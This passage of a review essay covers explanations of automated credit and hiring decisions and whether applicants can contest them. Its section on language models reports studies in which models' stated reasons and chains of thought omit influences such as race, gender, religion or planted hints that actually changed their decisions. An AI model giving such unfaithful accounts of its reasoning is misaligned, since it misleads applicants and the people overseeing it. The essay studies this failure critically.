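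The strongest reply is to ask narrower questions. "Would a debt of €8,000 have been enough?" has one answer, which the lender can find by running the model once, whereas "How much did debt matter?" has several defensible answers. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a set of ten features, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size they specify. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of narrow explanation in CK's case. The weakness of the approach is that the lender still decides which questions to answer.

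### Reasons that language models give in words

A language model that screens applicants can write reasons for its decisions, which makes it look easier to check than a credit score. Some models also write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. To test whether such text is faithful to the model, researchers usually change one detail of an application. If the decision changes but the stated reasons don't include that detail, the explanation omits something that affected the decision.

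In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks compared language models' decisions about résumés with the justifications the models gave. In one setting, a model invited Black and female candidates to interview 10 to 11% more often than otherwise identical white and male candidates. The researchers searched the models' justifications by keyword and with another language model, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

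Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. Their program has one language model suggest details that might matter, edits hundreds or thousands of applications to add or remove each one, and counts the decisions that change. They treat an influence as unstated if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unstated influences in all seven. Some of the larger ones were:

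| Decision | What the model favoured | Model | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Female candidates | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 points |
| Loan | Ethnic minority applicants | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 points |
| Loan | Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| Loan | A formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
| University place | Female applicants | QwQ-32B | 6.0 points |

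Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same ratio. The rejected applicant would have had a coherent financial reason and no hint that religion had made a difference.

The models' explanations did mention many other influences, such as international experience, so they weren't worthless. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned race and gender far more often than those of the other models. But Arcuschin and colleagues count an influence as stated even when an explanation mentions it only to dismiss it. If an explanation calls an applicant's heritage irrelevant but heritage still affects the model's decision, the explanation is false, and their method would not detect this.

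A model's chain of thought can reveal influences that its answer omits, but it does not always do so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answers of 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases. The hints were planted, so the figures may not apply to ordinary use. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that bias in five models' reasoning steps was not highly correlated with bias in their answers (the correlation was below 0.6 in most cases).

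Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' stated reasons by adding the information that was supposedly missing. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. When the stated reason for rejecting one was that its profile gave no date of death, for instance, Rastogi added a date and asked again. In one set of three small models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not clearly repeat in a second set. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the models' specific claims that a fact was missing were wrong, because the profile already contained it. A recruiter could check for that kind of mistake by reading the résumé.

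There is also evidence in favour of the reasons models give for their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argued that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether an employee would soon leave. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different person, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model that wrote it. For comparison, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would remove 25% of the errors. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides.

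Some explanations made predictions worse. For the ten models whose figures Mayne and colleagues list, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

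These findings are compatible with the hiring and loan experiments. A stated reason can describe the main financial considerations well enough to improve predictions and still omit a detail that changes a few decisions in a hundred, and that detail is the most important one for the applicants affected.

Newer and larger models do only somewhat better. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the smallest models gave badly misleading explanations about 13 to 15% of the time and the leading ones about 7%. Explanations improved steadily with size in one family of open models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones, and more reasoning helped little. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a similar model without its reasoning training and found the same number of unstated influences in loan decisions. The newest proprietary models in these tests, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5,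 already have successors, which may behave differently.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a decision in these tests may change by chance rather than because of the edited detail. Arcuschin and colleagues largely avoid this problem by testing each detail on hundreds of applications or more. A rejected applicant has only her own application, so even if she could resubmit it with one word changed and got a different answer, she would not know whether the word or chance had made the difference.

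## Whether explanations help people judge and contest decisions

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to its reader. A loan officer or recruiter needs to know whether to follow the model's recommendation, while an applicant needs to know whether to accept the result or contest it. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on people who make decisions with a model's help, but very few on the people those decisions affect.

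### Reading a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a readable model better than a black box. The study asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices, nearly all of them with help from a linear model. Participants saw the same apartments and almost the same predictions, but some saw the model's weights and others only its output, and the model used either two features or eight.

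Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

More worryingly, seeing the model's weights made people less likely to fully correct a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't, although the weights showed where the mistake came from. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd layout. When they added a note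 saying the apartment was unusual, the difference almost vanished. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better if they had made their own estimate before seeing the model.

This is limited evidence against Rudin's hope that people will spot errors in a model they can read, because the participants were lay people with a few minutes to spend, not analysts trying to improve the model. A bank could also act on the findings by having staff assess an application before seeing the score, and by flagging unusual cases.

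### Explanations and agreement

Several earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them think about the decision.

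Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, some participants saw the words that LIME had picked out as most important. For the admission test, the researchers wrote short explanations based on a textbook.

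On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance, and explanations showed no significant benefit on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews they helped people catch the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most people found those mistakes obvious.

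Fluent explanations from language models seem to have much the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make their predictions more accurate.

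*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions improved a little overall, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) suggests a reason. Explanations increased users' understanding and trust, and both partly accounted for their overreliance on the AI.

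Some studies are more favourable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that lay people interpreted radiology reports more accurately when the AI explained its answers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led non-experts to decide parole cases more fairly. But in an experiment with 410 personnel managers in Germany, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) found that the benefit of explanations depended on how much the managers knew about AI, and the managers may have overestimated their own knowledge.

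### The pooled results and the role of feedback

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with an AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. It measured the difference with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

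Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and which of the two was better to begin with mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Lenders usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff do, so on these figures, human review would make their decisions less accurate on average. It might still catch rare errors that a typical experiment doesn't include, such as a wrong entry in the file.

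Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had conditions where participants found out the correct answers. With explanations and this feedback, the human–AI combination outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the range of plausible values (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31.

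That is a large difference, but it comes from comparing separate studies, none of which varied the feedback. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, as did Marusich and colleagues, and explanations still didn't raise accuracy. Even if feedback explains the difference, lenders and recruiters get little of it about the people they turn away.

### A reviewer who knows more than the model

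One reason to have an employee review automated decisions is that the employee may know something the model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether explanations help people use such knowledge. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged invented candidates by their education and experience ratings. They made one decision before seeing a language model's recommendation and another afterwards. Halfway through, they also began receiving a personality-fit rating, which counted more than either of the others in the formula that set the correct answer. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

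In the second half, participants who saw only the recommendation ended up agreeing with it 77% of the time, compared with 81 to 82% for those who also saw the AI's reasoning. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw a short version and 15.0 for those who saw a long one. Part of this difference in gains may reflect a better start, since the reasoning had slightly helped people when they knew no more than the AI did.

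The effect is modest, and the participants weren't recruiters. But the effect matters for the human review that European law relies on, because an employee who reads a persuasive explanation next to every recommendation may review the recommendations less independently than one who reads no explanations.

### What makes a decision wrong

An applicant who thinks a lender was wrong to refuse her wants to contest the decision rather than seek recourse, so she needs grounds for having it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues set out to define what she would have to show.

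When a lender decides whether to approve a loan applicant, the normatively correct decision is to approve her if and only if she would repay. The epistemically correct decision depends on what her features justify. If p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x repays, and τ is the lender's threshold, the lender should approve her if p(x) > τ. The actual decision uses the lender's estimate of that probability and the data in its files, and either may be wrong.

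If a bank's threshold for lending is a 90% chance of repayment, refusing an applicant with an 87% chance is epistemically correct. The refusal is also normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. "Correct" means only that the decision fits the bank's own aims. She might still object that the threshold is too strict or that the bank discriminates, but Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such objections aside.

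They then distinguish four levels at which a decision can be open to challenge, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about what the applicant would do | Facts the lender overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her features | Wrong data, or disagreement between equally good models |
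| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for her or for someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is off for her or for someone similar | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

### Why a strange explanation isn't enough

Many scholars expect explanations to expose mistakes by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, even if common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

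In an example from German credit records, a model refused a request to borrow 1,344, but a counterfactual showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. This looks absurd, because two nearly identical applications should get the same answer. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the refusal stands.

LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight for the same applicant, meaning that a larger loan would raise the predicted chance of repayment. If larger loans are actually riskier, and LIME's line fits the model closely, then some of the model's probabilities must be wrong, but every decision could still be right. With a threshold of 50%, a lender that estimates someone's chance of repaying at 80% when it is really 60% would approve the loan either way.

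Anchors finds conditions that are enough to settle a model's decision. Suppose it shows that a model refuses everyone who has a certain kind of bank account and wants a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose also that large savings ought to be enough for approval. The model then wrongly refuses people with large savings who meet those conditions. An applicant without large savings learns only that the lender would wrongly refuse somebody else. An applicant with large savings has a good case, but she could have made it from the refusal letter alone.

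The model behind the first two examples was poor. It was right in about 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The logic of the examples doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a better model would probably produce fewer absurd results.

### Disagreement between equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence that could justify a reversal. One source is the Rashomon set, the many models that predict about as well as the lender's own. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and 40 of them would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse her. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are, so the lender's procedure had at least a 40% chance of producing a model that gets her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues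 want lenders to report this minimum, which is always the smaller of the two shares, to each applicant.

The figure describes the procedure rather than her particular refusal, which may well be correct. Equally good models often disagree about people close to the threshold, so many borderline applicants could make the same complaint. Agreement between models doesn't prove a decision correct either, because 100 models trained on the same flawed records can all be wrong. Still, if 40 equally good models would have approved her, the lender can't say that its data required a refusal, and she has a fair reason to ask for a person to review her case.

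### Wrong data: Glenn Rodríguez

In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described his case in The New York Times the following year. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the inputs to his score. But the company that makes COMPAS kept secret how it weighted the inputs, so he couldn't show how much the mistake mattered or persuade anyone to correct it. He went back to the board with the same score, argued for release despite it, and left prison in May 2017.

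Rodríguez already knew which entry in his data was wrong, so access to the data wasn't enough. He also needed to know what his score would have been with the correct entry. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people "what-if" access, which would let them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the results. With a single query, Rodríguez could have found out whether the mistake affected his score. If correcting an error changes the result, an organisation that trusts its model has little choice but to accept the new result.

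### Facts the model never considered

A decision can also be reasonable given the model's data but unreasonable once other evidence is considered. Suppose software flags a student's essay as the work of a chatbot. The text may look like machine writing, so she can't fault the software's estimate. But she can produce handwritten notes and a version history showing that she wrote the essay over several weeks. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available.

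They also offer a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions when they use more evidence. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but at the stricter thresholds that lenders use, more evidence can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 91% chance of repaying and the threshold is 90%. The lender approves them all, and 18 default. New evidence shows that 100 of them have an 89% chance and the other 100 have a 93% chance. The lender now refuses the first 100, 89 of whom would have repaid, and approves the other 100, 7 of whom default. Its wrong decisions have risen from 18 to 96. The lender is still better off by its own standard, because a threshold of 90% implies that one default is as bad as nine lost customers.

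This objection does not defeat the student's case, because her evidence is strong and all supports the same conclusion. In practice, however, the school has no model for weighing handwritten notes, so she has to explain why they matter, and a staff member has to judge them knowing that the student will have left out anything that counts against her.

### What the GDPR already provides

Freiesleben and colleagues say that people who face solely automated decisions in the EU arguably already have rights to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view under Article 22 would let them submit new facts. Under Recital 71, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, which supports letting people see their records. The right to an explanation, read broadly, would cover what-if queries and a report on how much the predictions of equally good models differ.

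The claims about new facts and personal records are the strongest, because they rest on rights that the GDPR states outright. What-if queries go somewhat beyond the counterfactual that the EU Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, because the applicant would choose which data to vary. A right to hear about rival models has the least legal support, because the duty to explain covers what a company "actually applied", and a lender never applied the models it didn't choose.

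### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote apply a lower standard, asking whether information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it wouldn't justify overturning the decision. A counterfactual can meet that standard. For example, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is a good reason to reopen a case, and possibly to reverse the decision. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who weren't considering discrimination.

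Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a Black woman but accept her if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test every combination of traits. If each trait has two values, there are 7 possible combinations of changes for three traits and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses the counterfactual can easily choose one that doesn't reveal discrimination.

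Another of their examples shows how an explanation can lead someone to better evidence. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he wouldn't be if he weren't vegan. This is generally reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but it helps him see that he should bring up his diagnosis, which he might not have thought to mention otherwise. In the other paper's terms, the diagnosis is overruling evidence.

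Yaojun can only do this if he knows a lot about iron and fatigue. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, would therefore provide case workers, who could suggest what to ask the model and recognise a useful answer.

The two papers agree on most practical points. Both argue that a counterfactual chosen by the decision maker is not enough on its own, and that people should be able to check their data and put their own questions to the model. They differ mainly on how much evidence a person should need to challenge a decision. The lower standard seems fairer for a first complaint, because an applicant is unlikely to have proof before anyone has looked into her case, but the lender would have to pay for more reviews.

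### What applicants themselves do

Hardly any research tracks whether real applicants who received an explanation challenged the decision, or whether they won. Court cases such as CK's show what can happen, but they involve unusually persistent people. Most studies ask people about imaginary decisions. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), for instance, reports interviews with 19 people in a small British city about fictional cases with different styles of explanation.

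People want explanations. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) surveyed recent job applicants, and four in ten said they wouldn't apply to the same employer again if it gave them no explanation, but 44% wouldn't have paid anything to get one.

People may also value a fair procedure for reasons other than correcting mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between hypothetical screening systems that differed in their error rates, explanations and rights of appeal. Participants did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, as they should have if they wanted it only to correct them. This fits the view that people are owed reasons as a matter of respect, though people choosing between hypothetical systems may not respond as they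 would after being turned down for a job.

A lender could test the practical value of explanations fairly cheaply by randomly sending refused applicants a standard letter, a counterfactual, or a copy of their data with a few what-if queries. It could then count how many in each group asked for a review, how many got the decision reversed, and how many of those repaid their loans.
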